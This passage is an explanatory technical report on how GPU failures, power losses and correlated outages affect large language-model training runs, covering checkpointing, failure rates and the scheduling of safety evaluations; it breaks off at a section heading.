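# How sudden hardware loss affects AI training runs and their safety checks

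## What a training run consists of, how its hardware fails, and which safety checks it carries

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Software feeds the model batches of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions slightly. For the largest language models, this takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of synchronised specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). At that scale, some hardware fails every day.

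When hardware fails during training, the job stops, software swaps out the bad machine, and training resumes from a saved copy, usually without anyone outside the engineering team noticing. But a sudden failure also raises two safety questions. It might subtly damage the model, and it might cause the team to skip a scheduled safety evaluation, which tests for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. Companies have published a good deal about how their hardware fails, but little about how those failures affect their safety checks.

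### One training step

In each training step, the model processes one batch of data and its weights change once. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online book on training with GPU clusters, divides the step into three parts. The forward pass runs the batch through the model to produce predictions. The backward pass computes the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error would change if each weight were increased slightly. Then a rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. Batches in recent runs hold roughly 4 to 60 million tokens (words or pieces of words). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, puts the average step at about 20 seconds.

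The usual optimizer, Adam, does not act on the latest gradient alone. For each weight it keeps two running averages, one of the gradients (*m*) and one of their squares (*v*). With a new gradient *g* it computes

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*  and  *v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

and then moves the weight by −η*m*/√*v*, leaving aside two small corrections. Here β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers just below 1, and η is the learning rate, which follows a schedule over the run. So the next update depends on the history of the run as well as on the present weights, and anyone who wants to continue an interrupted run exactly has to have kept that history.

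### Splitting the model, and the all-reduce

Training a large model takes more memory than one chip has. Mixed-precision training commonly uses 16 bytes per weight: 2 for a working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the Adam optimizer's two averages. For a model with 405 billion weights, Hugging Face puts the total at 6,480 gigabytes. An H100, the GPU used in many of the runs described here, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing these values alone would fill 81 of them.

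Engineers therefore divide the work in several ways at once. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, sorts the methods by what each one splits:

- Data parallelism splits the batch. Each replica, a group of chips that together hold one full copy of the model, trains on its own share of the data.
- Tensor parallelism splits single weight matrices, so that several chips compute one layer together.
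- Pipeline parallelism splits the model by depth, with early layers on some chips and later layers on others.
- Context (or sequence) parallelism splits long inputs.
- Expert parallelism applies to models built from many specialised sub-networks and spreads those out.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined the first four methods to train Llama 3. Meta kept tensor parallelism, which needs the fastest links, inside single servers, and ran data parallelism across the slower long-distance network. A later Meta experiment used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, spread over four buildings.

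The layout determines what is lost when a chip fails. A replica that loses a chip is missing a slice of the model and cannot finish its step. If other replicas hold complete copies, they still have that slice. But Llama 3's layout also divided the optimizer values among the data-parallel chips to save memory, and in such a layout a chip failure can lose values that no other chip held.

At the end of a step the replicas have to agree. They have seen different data and computed different gradients, and they combine them in an all-reduce. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, part of the chip maker's documentation, defines the summing version this way: each of *k* participants supplies an array of numbers, and each receives the same result,

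out[*i*] = in₀[*i*] + in₁[*i*] + … + in₍ₖ₋₁₎[*i*].

Suppose three replicas compute gradients of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5 for the same weight. The all-reduce gives each replica the sum, 0.6. Each then divides by three and uses the average, 0.2, to update its copy of the weight. If the replicas were identical before the step, they remain identical after it, without having to compare weights.

In an ordinary synchronous run, every chip waits for the slowest one, so one dead chip stops the whole job. The chips also accept whatever data they receive. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single corrupted gradient from one machine can contaminate the update on all of them. A warning in NVIDIA's documentation is also relevant to interrupted runs: if the chips do not all make the same collective call with the same count and type of data, the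 outcome is undefined, and hangs, crashes and data corruption are possible.

### The training state

The training state is everything a run needs in order to continue exactly as if nothing had happened. Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, a paper on ByteDance's system for saving it, separate what sits in GPU memory from what sits in the ordinary memory of the host computer. Put together, the parts are these:

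- the weights, including the more precise copy;
- the optimizer values, Adam's *m* and *v* for every weight;
- the position in the data, without which the run would skip some text or train on it twice;
- the random-number state, which fixes the "random" choices still to come;
- the schedules and counters, above all the step number and the learning-rate schedule.

Both kinds of memory lose their contents when the power fails. The training state survives only if a checkpoint, a copy of the state at a given step, is stored somewhere the failure does not reach.

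The parts of a checkpoint differ greatly in size. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) notes that optimizer values make up most of it. Foreman's measurements are consistent with this. A model with 20 billion weights produced a 232-gigabyte checkpoint, or 11.6 bytes per weight, which is close to the sum of 4 bytes for a full-precision weight and 8 for Adam's averages. The checkpoint omits gradients because the next step computes new ones.

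The position in the data is tiny by comparison but easier to get wrong. It can be more than a single number. ByteDance's data loader, for instance, keeps a buffer of text that it has read but not yet assembled into a batch, and that buffer is also part of the state. Replicas hold spare copies of each other's weights but not of their positions in the data, because each replica works through different text.

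### Loud faults and silent ones

A fail-stop failure halts a machine or a job and so announces itself. A GPU drops off its server's internal connection, the driver logs an error code, the other chips wait for an all-reduce that never completes, and the job ends. Silent data corruption (SDC) is a hardware fault that gives a wrong result with no error signal. The chip gets a multiplication wrong and carries on. Memory chips have error-correcting codes that catch many flipped bits, but SDC slips past such system-level detection, as *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) explains. (The codes guard stored numbers, and a number that was wrong before it reached memory looks perfectly healthy to them.)

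Many faults fall somewhere in between. On 23 May 2026 a training job at Argonne stopped logging after its 37th step, with no error message or crashed process. After 30 minutes without output, a watchdog program killed the job, replaced one machine largely by guesswork, and restarted it. Foreman presents this as a success for the automation, which it was, but it also shows how little information a hang can leave. Hardware can also slow down without failing. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from a Korean infrastructure company on a cluster of 504 GPUs, found that operators kept excluding the same few machines, some of which were only slow. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions.

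Losing machines all at once is a fail-stop failure, and about as easy to notice as any. A power cut stops the computation but does not in itself put wrong numbers into the model. Any lasting damage has to come from something that accompanies or follows the stop, such as a half-written save, a botched restart or a chip that comes back faulty.

### How often runs stop

The best-known figures on interruptions come from Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days the team logged 466 interruptions, of which 47 were planned, for things like firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected. The run needed significant manual intervention only three times and still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

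Meta's run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days (1,296 hours), or once every 2.78 hours, including planned stops. That figure has since circulated as the rate of hardware failures. Wan and colleagues, in the paper on ByteDance's infrastructure, use it once for hardware failures and once, correctly, for interruptions. The 419 unexpected interruptions came about every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware trouble, so hardware failures came about every four hours.

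None of this means the chips were bad. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) gives the standard relation:

time between failures of the cluster = time between interruptions per chip ÷ number of chips.

Llama 3's training run was interrupted every 3.1 hours on average. Multiplying by its 16,384 chips gives about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, between interruptions per chip. That is respectable reliability for one chip, but a run with 16,384 of them still stops almost eight times a day. This calculation applies to independent faults and is of little use for estimating correlated loss, where one power fault, fire or attack takes out many machines together.

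For a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues classify 678 unexpected interruptions. Hardware again accounts for 78%, but the mix has changed:

| Cause | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,384 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU (computation) | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the server's internal bus (PCIe) | no such category | 122 (18.0%) |
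| Timeouts in GPU communication | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Operating-system kernel fault | no such category | 39 (5.8%) |
| System reboot | no such category | 38 (5.6%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%), with other numerical errors |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
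| Everything else | 62 (14.8%) | 20 (2.9%) |
| Total | 419 | 678 |

(The Llama 3 paper prints 30.1% beside its 148 faulty GPUs. The counts do add up to 419, so the percentage is probably the slip, and GPU problems of all kinds then come to 64% of the total rather than the 58.7% in the paper's text.)

The fall in faulty GPUs is real progress, which Meta credits to fixing particular faults and removing malfunctioning chips quickly. The apparent fourfold rise in silent corruption is harder to interpret, partly because the newer category also includes numerical errors such as NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid answer. All 37 cases also came from just seven servers, so a few bad machines can change the percentage substantially. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google has estimated one silent corruption event every week or two during the training of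 its Gemini models. All these numbers cover only the corruption that somebody noticed, which is a serious gap because silent corruption is easy to miss.

ByteDance's broader and messier data cover 778,135 training jobs over three months. Wan and colleagues count 39,687 explicit failures, which came with a usable error message or exit code, and 6,096 implicit ones, which did not. (The paper's introduction gives slightly lower totals, 38,236 and 5,948.) Another 9,582 interruptions were manual restarts, where engineers stopped a job to change code or data. Errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's software layer for GPUs, were the most common, with 19,968 cases. Jobs hung in 5,506 cases, and only 148 cases involved NaN values. Since most of the jobs were far smaller than a frontier run, the table is a poor guide to how often a frontier run stops. It is more useful for showing how misleading symptoms can be.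 In one month, ByteDance's large jobs had 62 incidents of illegal memory access, 41 of which came from the engineers' own code rather than the infrastructure.

Some interruptions involve no loss of hardware. In 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, restarting training on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures. *Leto* (2026), a paper on fast recovery, compares this with a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the processes would have been enough for 73% of failures. The two settings differ too much for an average of these figures to be meaningful.

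The published numbers fit together worst at the largest scale. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on the 32,000-GPU job, and one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Assume eight GPUs per server, the usual number for H100s, and scale up:

- 100,000 GPUs ÷ 8 = 12,500 servers
- 12,500 × 2.3 ÷ 1,000 = 28.75 interruptions a day
- 1,440 minutes ÷ 28.75 ≈ 50 minutes between interruptions

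A failure every 18 minutes means 80 a day, nearly three times as many. The paper does not explain the gap. It does not state the number of GPUs per server, but the figures would agree only with fewer than three, which is implausible. It also describes the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. The larger cluster may have been newer and less stable, or the links between buildings may have added failures, but both explanations are guesses.

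The difference affects the paper's argument. If a conventional run fails every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to restart, it spends (18 − 10) ÷ 18 = 44% of its time training, which Meta calls unacceptable. If it failed every 50 minutes, it would spend 80% of its time training, the same share Meta calculates for its new fault-tolerant method at the higher failure rate.

Other estimates fall in the middle of that range. Llama 3's rate of unexpected interruptions, scaled to 100,000 GPUs, gives one every 30 minutes, and Lablup cites a separate estimate of the same size. Lablup's own 17 failures in 55 days scale to one about every 23 minutes, but with so few events, the agreement may be luck. *MCCL* estimates less than half an hour between failures from network links alone, assuming each link fails once in five years. Someone planning a run of this size could reasonably expect a failure every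 half hour and treat one every 18 minutes as the bad case.

### The checks attached to a run

Wan and colleagues describe a ByteDance job that hung during an evaluation step. Software isolated six machines and restarted the run, and several days of stress testing then traced the hang to defective processor cores in two of them. The evaluation measured general ability, not safety, but a safety evaluation on the same machines would presumably have hung too. Model evaluations are also one of the ways engineers at Meta discover silent corruption.

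The safety checks on a run are of three kinds:

- Evaluations of checkpoints. A separate job loads a checkpoint and tests the model. At ByteDance this happens automatically and periodically, on machines outside the training job, and Wan and colleagues, in the ByteCheckpoint paper, counted 19,844 occasions in six months when an evaluation needed a checkpoint converted to a different number of chips, against 1,870 for resuming pre-training. Those tests measure quality. A safety evaluation needs the same two things, a readable checkpoint and free machines, and also something to trigger it.
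- Automatic monitors of training. Software watches the loss (the model's prediction error), the size of the gradient and similar signals. ByteDance's system treats a fivefold jump in either, or any NaN, as a sign of a fault. Such monitors follow the health of the run, and a model could pick up a dangerous ability while every curve stayed smooth.
- Reviews before internal use or release. People look at the evaluation results and decide whether the model may go to the company's own staff or to the public. Where a rule blocks that move until a named check has passed, the rule is a gate. The reviewers depend on the run's records to know which checkpoint the evaluators tested and whether the test finished.

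## Saving a run so that a sudden loss cannot destroy it

When a power cut wipes the memory of every training machine, only what the engineers saved beforehand remains of the run. Saving more often reduces how much training they lose. The way they write the files determines whether the last save is usable, and writing them carelessly is one of the few ways that losing machines alone could leave a damaged model behind. Where they keep the copies determines which disasters the run can survive.

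### How often to save

Saving more often slows normal training but reduces the time lost after a failure. Engineers balance these effects with the Young/Daly rule, which goes back to a formula Young published in 1974.

Suppose each save stops training for a time δ, the team saves once every T, and failures come on average M apart. The run then loses time in two ways:

- Saving takes δ out of every T, which is a share of δ/T.
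- A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys T/2 of training. With one failure per M, that is a share of T/(2M).

The total cost is δ/T + T/(2M). Its slope with respect to T is zero at the lowest point:

−δ/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, and therefore T = √(2δM).

*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) also derives the rule by minimising lost time, and Daly (2006) gives a first-order derivation with a similar result. The time needed to restart doesn't affect the best T because it is the same whatever the interval.

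Llama 3's unexpected interruptions came about 3.1 hours (11,160 seconds) apart. If each save takes 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 11,160) ≈ 818 seconds, or about 14 minutes. For a cluster that fails every 18 minutes and saves in 10 seconds, the best interval is √(2 × 10 × 1,080) ≈ 147 seconds, or about 2.5 minutes, which is roughly seven training steps.

At the best interval, saving takes as much time as redoing lost work, and together they take up a fraction √(2δ/M) of training time. That is 7.3% in the first example and 13.6% in the second. The second cluster loses nearly twice the share, even though it saves three times as fast, because it fails ten times as often.

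Fortunately the rule is forgiving. An interval *k* times the best one multiplies the cost by (*k* + 1/*k*)/2, so a team that saves half as often as it should pays only 25% more. Lablup compared the rule with practice on its 504-GPU cluster, where runs ended abnormally once every 56.2 hours on average. The run had three phases, which differed in the length of the text sequences:

| Sequence length (tokens) | Save time | Actual interval | Best interval | Actual cost | Lowest possible cost |
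|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 18 s | 133.5 min | 44.9 min | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| 32,000 | 31.7 s | 199 min | 59.7 min | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| 100,000 | 30 s | 81.5 min | 58.1 min | 1.82% | 1.72% |

Lablup reports the lowest possible loss of training time only for the last phase, so the figures for the other two come from the formula. By saving only a third as often as they should have, the operators lost about one percentage point of training time, which is expensive on a large cluster but hardly threatens the run.

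The rule assumes that failures occur at random, regardless of when the last save took place. Lablup's data fit this assumption only on average. The 23 runs that ended abnormally lost an average of 0.98 hours, close to the 1.1 hours that half the usual interval would predict. But that average combines jobs that operators stopped just after a save, which lost a few minutes, with unexpected failures that destroyed two or three hours of work. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on replacing failed machines without stopping the job, notes that failures can also come in bursts and suggests using the measured distribution of lost steps instead of assuming half an interval. *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, calls the rule an approximation and asks in its subtitle whether one should always follow it.

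The "save time" in the formula is the time for which training stops, which can be much shorter than the time until the checkpoint is safe. *MegaScale* (2024), a paper on ByteDance's training system, describes a save in two stages. Each GPU first copies its state into the memory of its host computer, which takes several seconds, and then resumes training. A background process then moves the copy to a distributed file system. If the power fails before that process finishes, the new copy is lost with everything else in memory, and the run falls back to the previous checkpoint.

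The second stage can be slow. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gemini*, a paper from Rice University and Amazon Web Services (AWS) that has nothing to do with Google's models of that name, estimate the average time that a failure wastes as

time to complete a save + half the interval + time to read the checkpoint back.

They calculate that MT-NLG, a very large language model from 2022, would take 42 minutes to save over a storage link of 20 gigabits per second. A new save cannot start until the last one has finished, so saves are at least 42 minutes apart. The average waste is then 42 + 21 + 42 = 105 minutes, even if training never pauses. Saving in the background can also slow training. In *FFTrainer*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured training steps seven times as long while a background save competed for the connection between the GPUs and their host.

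### Writing a checkpoint that a crash cannot leave half-finished

A large checkpoint consists of many files, because each machine writes its own part, or shard. On Lablup's cluster, 60 machines together wrote 1,295 gigabytes per save. When a program writes a file, the operating system usually accepts the data into memory, reports success, and sends the data to storage later. In Lablup's measurements, the average write request took 2.03 seconds, including 1.89 seconds waiting in a queue. If the power fails during that wait, the program may already have logged the save as successful, even though the data never reached storage.

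More ordinary problems can also interrupt a save. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 2,755 cases of insufficient disk space and 1,104 errors in the distributed file system.

In the simplest scheme, each of four machines keeps one file called "latest" and overwrites it at every save. Suppose the files hold step 100, and the power fails during the save of step 200, after machines 1 and 2 have finished but before machines 3 and 4 have started. All four files are complete, have the right size, and would pass a check of their own contents, but two are from step 200 and two are from step 100.

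Loading software that checks only the shapes of the arrays would accept this set, and training would resume with half of the model's weights 100 steps older than the other half. The optimizer's running averages would be mismatched in the same way. If the weights had changed a lot between the two steps, the loss would probably jump and someone would investigate. Late in a run, when each step changes the weights only slightly, the jump might be small enough to pass for noise. This failure is possible but not documented. It shows how a power loss could corrupt a model even though it doesn't put wrong numbers into the model by itself.

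A restart can similarly resume from the wrong position in the data. In the 100,000-GPU design that Salpekar and colleagues describe, Meta writes the weights and optimizer values to durable storage every 100 steps, but writes the data positions of all GPUs to a small file at every step. After a total loss, the newest position could be up to 99 steps ahead of the newest weights. A restart that used the newest version of each would skip the text between them, so it has to use the data position from the same step as the saved weights.

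Databases and file systems solved this kind of problem long ago. The software never overwrites the last good copy, and a single small action, which either happens completely or does not happen, decides whether the new copy counts. For a checkpoint, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Each machine writes its shard to a temporary file in a new directory for that step. The previous checkpoint stays where it is.
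2. The machine flushes the file. This means that it orders the operating system to send everything to the storage device and waits for confirmation. (On Linux the command is `fsync`.)
3. The machine records a checksum, a short number calculated from the contents of the shard. Any accidental change to the contents will almost certainly change the checksum.
4. Once every machine has confirmed its shard, one coordinating process writes a manifest. This lists every shard with its step number, size and checksum, and describes how the shards fit together.
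5. The coordinator flushes the manifest and then makes the commit mark. It may rename the temporary directory to its final name, or write a tiny file called something like "complete".

On restart, the software looks for the newest checkpoint with a commit mark and compares every shard with the manifest. If anything is missing or different, it tries the checkpoint before that. A crash before the commit mark leaves uncommitted files, which the software ignores on restart. In the example with four machines, the run would resume from the intact checkpoint at step 100.

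Each of these parts prevents a failure that the others do not. Without the flush, the commit mark might reach storage before the data it marks as complete. Checksums are needed to detect truncated or damaged files, but they would not have caught the mixture of steps 100 and 200, because each file was intact. Catching that mixture requires the manifest, since only the manifest ties the shards to one step.

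How a checkpoint is committed depends on the storage. Renaming a directory is all-or-nothing on an ordinary Linux file system, but many cloud storage services have no equivalent operation, so the usual commit mark there is a small file that the coordinator uploads last. Engineers have to wait until the new checkpoint has its mark before deleting old ones. They also have good reason to keep several, because a checksum shows only that a file has not changed since the save and cannot detect a polluted checkpoint, whose numbers were already wrong when it was saved.

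Keeping several checkpoints takes space. Storage use on Lablup's cluster grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly from checkpoints. The save procedure has to withstand a disk filling up partway through a save.

Systems that save to memory follow the same principle with two buffers. Wang and colleagues keep one buffer for the last complete copy and one for the copy in progress. Xie and colleagues swap the two at every step, so a failure during copying always leaves the older buffer intact. Their software also delays the next weight update until the copy is complete, because otherwise the copy could mix values from before and after the update. Wan and colleagues explain that ByteDance's restart software picks the latest copy that had been both transferred out of the GPU and converted into a storable format.

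A team can test this by killing a small job at many different moments during a save and checking what it resumes from. Xie and colleagues used timers to end processes and trigger communication and storage errors in live jobs. To test the save, the timer would need to go off between the writing of the first shard and the commit mark, because the bad cases occur there.

### Copies in the memory of other machines

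The network that links the GPUs is usually much faster than the connection to durable storage. Gemini, a system by Wang and colleagues, uses this network to save the training state. Each machine copies its part of the state into its own ordinary memory and into that of at least one other machine. The software breaks the copies into small pieces and sends them when the network would otherwise be idle. On 16 machines training a model with 100 billion weights, a step took 62 seconds and a copy took less than three, so Gemini could save at every step without slowing the training.

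If a program crashes but its machine survives, the machine reloads its own copy. If the machine itself fails, its replacement fetches the partner's copy. The run returns to remote storage, where Gemini saves once every three hours, only if every machine holding a copy of some part is lost. All machines must then load the remote checkpoint. Most still hold recent copies, but these come from a later step, and combining them with the remote checkpoint would create the mixture described above.

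Fetching the state from a partner takes under three seconds, but in the test on 16 machines, detecting the failure, converting the copies into files and warming up the restarted job took about seven minutes. Getting a replacement machine brought the total to around 12 minutes.

ByteRobust, the ByteDance system that Wan and colleagues describe, also copies the state to partner machines at every step. On 16,384 GPUs, each save stopped training for 0.02 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for a conventional blocking save. With a save time of 0.02 seconds and failures 3.1 hours apart, the Young/Daly rule gives a best interval of 21 seconds, or about one step.

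Whether a copy survives depends partly on which machine holds it. ByteRobust sometimes removes a whole group of machines when it cannot identify the faulty one, so it stores each copy outside the groups to which the original belongs. Wang and colleagues compared two arrangements for a cluster that keeps two copies of each machine's data. Machines can form closed pairs that back each other up, or a ring in which each machine sends its copy to the next. With four machines, there are six ways to lose two at once. Two of the six destroy both copies of some machine's data if the machines are in pairs, compared with four if they are in a ring. Closed pairs are therefore safer, and they use the same amount of memory and network traffic.

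When several replicas train side by side, other machines already hold copies of the weights, as the next section explains, so Xie and colleagues send only the optimizer values across the network. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes REFT, a method that uses erasure coding and needs less storage than a full second copy. The machines store extra data from which they can reconstruct a missing part, as some disk arrays do.

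The survey also concludes that copies in memory may be less durable than traditional storage, and that a run needs both. Safety evaluations are one reason to keep durable checkpoints. The copies in memory are replaced every step or two, so an evaluator who wants to test the model from step 50,000 next week needs a durable checkpoint from that step. A team that cut back its durable saves because it seldom needed them for restarts could leave its evaluators without the checkpoints they need.

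### Testing the premise that machines fail one at a time

Wan and colleagues write that "simultaneous failures involving multiple nodes are extremely rare" (a node is one machine). They use this premise to decide how many spare machines to keep ready. They model failures as independent events and keep enough spares to suffice 99% of the time, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines. Keeping copies on a single partner machine depends on much the same premise, because this protection fails only if both machines fail at the same time.

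For a feel of how far the premise can stretch, take 1,200 machines in 600 random pairs, where each machine holds a copy of its partner's part of the training state. Suppose that some number of machines vanish at once, and that chance decides which. After the first loss, 1,199 machines remain, and 1,198 of them can go without completing a broken pair. After a second harmless loss, 1,196 of the remaining 1,198 are safe, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the probability that every pair keeps at least one member:

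(1,198/1,199) × (1,196/1,198) × (1,194/1,197) × …

| Machines lost at random | Chance that at least one pair loses both copies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 32 | 35% |
| 50 | 66% |
| 100 | 99% |

The last figure may seem surprising, since 100 machines are only a twelfth of the cluster. But 100 machines form 4,950 possible couples, each with a 1 in 1,199 chance of being partners, so on average about four pairs will lose both members. One such pair is enough to send the whole run back to durable storage. (Wang and colleagues give a general formula for a lower limit on the chance of recovery. For ten lost machines it gives 96.2%, in line with the table. For 100 it gives zero, which is true but not very informative.)

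Peer copies work very well against everyday failures but are almost useless against the random loss of a twelfth of the cluster. A real disaster would take out machines that share something, such as a network switch, a power supply or a building, rather than a random set.

ByteDance included an event of this kind in its own tests of how quickly ByteRobust recovers. Wan and colleagues simulated a switch failure that took out 32 machines and gave this case a fixed weight of 1%. They had to set the weight by hand because planning can't assume that machines fail independently when one switch can take out many of them. If failures were independent and four spares were enough 99% of the time, the chance of losing 32 machines together would be less than one in 10³⁰.

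Whether a copy of each part survives depends on where the partners are. If all 32 machines under the switch are partners of one another, the run loses both copies of all 32 machines' parts, but it keeps one copy of each if every partner is under a different switch. ByteRobust's rule keeps partners out of the same working groups. Those groups depend on how the software divides the model, so the rule alone does not put partners on different switches or power supplies.

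Xie and colleagues account for the physical layout. They first assume that machines fail independently, each with a one-in-a-million chance per step. With 128 parts and one extra copy of each, the chance of losing both copies of any part over 100,000 steps is about 128 × (10⁻⁶)² × 10⁵, or roughly 1 in 78,000. They then suppose that whole switches or racks each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per step, and that the copies are on different ones. The risk over the run rises to 12.8%, which they call "non-negligible for safety-critical runs". A second extra copy brings it back to about 1 in 78,000.

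The calculation assumes a high failure rate for switches. It also again assumes that failures are independent, this time for switches, but two racks may share a power feed, and two power feeds may share a substation. However many copies a team keeps in the memory of one cluster, a single event could destroy them all.

### Losses that reached many sites

In March 2026, drone strikes hit AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, showing that one conflict can threaten data centres in different countries. Anyone planning for correlated loss would once have treated such sites as independent.

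The second event came on 22 July in northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. According to PJM, which operates the largest electricity grid in the United States, a mechanical failure put a high-voltage line out of service at 7:56 in the morning. Data centres across the area disconnected from the grid. McLaughlin, reporting for Reuters that day, put the drop in demand at more than 3 gigawatts, about 3% of the grid's total. PJM later raised the figure to about 3.8 gigawatts.

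According to PJM, data centres disconnected in two waves. The first removed 2,970 megawatts of demand from the grid. That sudden drop pushed the voltage up, and the high voltage led further data centres, with a demand of 1,099 megawatts, to disconnect. The two waves add up to more than the 3,779-megawatt fall in demand that PJM measured, and its account does not explain the difference. Because the first wave caused the second, the two were not independent failures.

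These figures measure electricity demand that left the grid when the sites moved to backup power, not computers that stopped. Power Magazine describes the usual sequence: a switch acts within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, batteries take over, generators receive a signal to start, and the building continues computing. A successful transfer would not have interrupted a training run in such a building.

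PJM and the Reuters report mention no training run that stopped, and no run is publicly known to have been hit in either the Virginia event or the Gulf strikes. A company would have little reason to announce one, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none was hit. Both events are best read as evidence that sudden hardware loss is a real risk. In Virginia, a fault on one power line made data centres across a region depend on their batteries and generators at the same moment, and any site where those had failed would have lost power.

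PJM lists similar events of about 1,500 megawatts in July 2024 and February 2025. US regulators have ordered new reliability standards for data centres, but the requirements on staying connected through a disturbance are not due until 2027.

### What it would cost to lose every replica at once

Meta's design for 100,000 GPUs spreads replicas across several buildings, and a replica that fails recovers by copying the current state from a healthy one. The durable checkpoint is for what Salpekar and colleagues call a "full system reboot", when no replica is left to copy from. Because the replicas are identical, only one needs to write the weights and optimizer values to the checkpoint.

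With a durable save every 100 steps and steps of about 20 seconds, the saves are 2,000 seconds apart, or just over 33 minutes. A total loss would destroy half of that on average, about 16.7 minutes of training, which is also the figure that Xie and colleagues calculate. Restarting all 100,000 GPUs takes up to another ten minutes. In GPU time:

- Average case: 16.7 + 10 = 26.7 minutes, or about 44,000 GPU-hours.
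- Loss just before a save: 33.3 + 10 = 43.3 minutes, or about 72,000 GPU-hours.

If the machines fail while a save is still being written to storage, the run has to go back one checkpoint further, and the time already spent on that save is added to the second figure. The loss is expensive, but 27 minutes is about 0.03% of a two-month run.

The Young/Daly rule gave 2.5 minutes for a cluster with failures 18 minutes apart, but an interval of 33 minutes doesn't necessarily violate it. Most of those failures can be recovered from without the durable checkpoint, so the relevant M is the time between total losses. Assuming a 10-second pause for each save, a 33-minute interval would be best if the entire cluster went down every 2.3 days. If that happened once a year, the rule would suggest saving every seven hours.

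Few teams would want to follow the rule in this case, because it minimises the average time lost over many failures, and a total loss may happen once in a run or never. It makes more sense for a team to decide how much training it could bear to lose and save at least that often. Frequent durable saves also give evaluators more models to test and engineers more points to return to if they discover corruption.

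All of these calculations assume that the machines come back and that the storage survived. A fire that destroyed the building could also destroy the durable checkpoint if it were stored on the same site. To guard against this, the operator can occasionally copy a checkpoint to a distant site, preferably one that shares neither a power grid nor a likely attacker with the first. At 12 bytes per weight, the checkpoint of a model with 405 billion weights is about 4.9 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can transfer in six and a half minutes. Making a copy every six hours would limit the loss to little more than six hours of training. Each copy would also be another complete set of weights that someone could steal, so the distant site would need the same security as the first.

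A checkpoint stored at a distant site preserves the training progress, but the team still needs machines to resume the run. After a power fault, the team can expect to restart on the same hardware within minutes or hours. If an attack or a fire destroyed tens of thousands of GPUs, the team would have to find another cluster before it could load the checkpoint, and that cluster might well have a different number of chips.

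## When machines vanish in the middle of a training step

When a cluster loses some of its machines partway through a step, the remaining machines can end up with different versions of the model, but only if the software keeps training through the failure. In ordinary synchronous training, one lost chip stops the whole job, and every machine then reloads the same checkpoint. Newer designs keep the remaining machines running, so they need extra software to keep the weights consistent after each failure, which happens dozens of times a day on the largest clusters.

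### When one failure stops everything

Chips update their weights only after the all-reduce. When one chip fails, the others get stuck waiting in the all-reduce and still hold the weights they had before the step. A few may have finished the all-reduce and updated their weights before a time limit ended the job, but reloading the checkpoint on every chip makes the weights consistent again, with the loss of some work.

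Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FAILBENCH*, killed one worker process in each of eight training set-ups on eight GPUs. Six of the eight stopped completely, including every set-up that used all-reduce, pipeline parallelism or tensor parallelism. The surviving processes waited about 600 seconds before the failure was detected, which is the default time limit in PyTorch, the software library they used. Lowering the limit to 30 or 120 seconds cut the detection time to match, but setting the environment variable `NCCL_TIMEOUT` did not change the limit.

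In one of the two set-ups that kept going, a central server averaged whatever gradients arrived within five seconds. Losing one of its seven workers slowed this set-up by about 14%, roughly that worker's share. In the other, each machine averaged its weights with its neighbours', with no central exchange. After the failure, this set-up processed 18% more samples per second because the failed worker's neighbours had one fewer machine to wait for, but it learned no faster. The large runs described so far use neither approach.

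When every GPU has to stop, restarting takes longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues measured about 200 seconds to reconnect 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. The first step after a restart can take several more minutes. These delays add up to the ten-minute restart that led Meta to look for a way to keep most of the cluster running.

### A half-finished exchange

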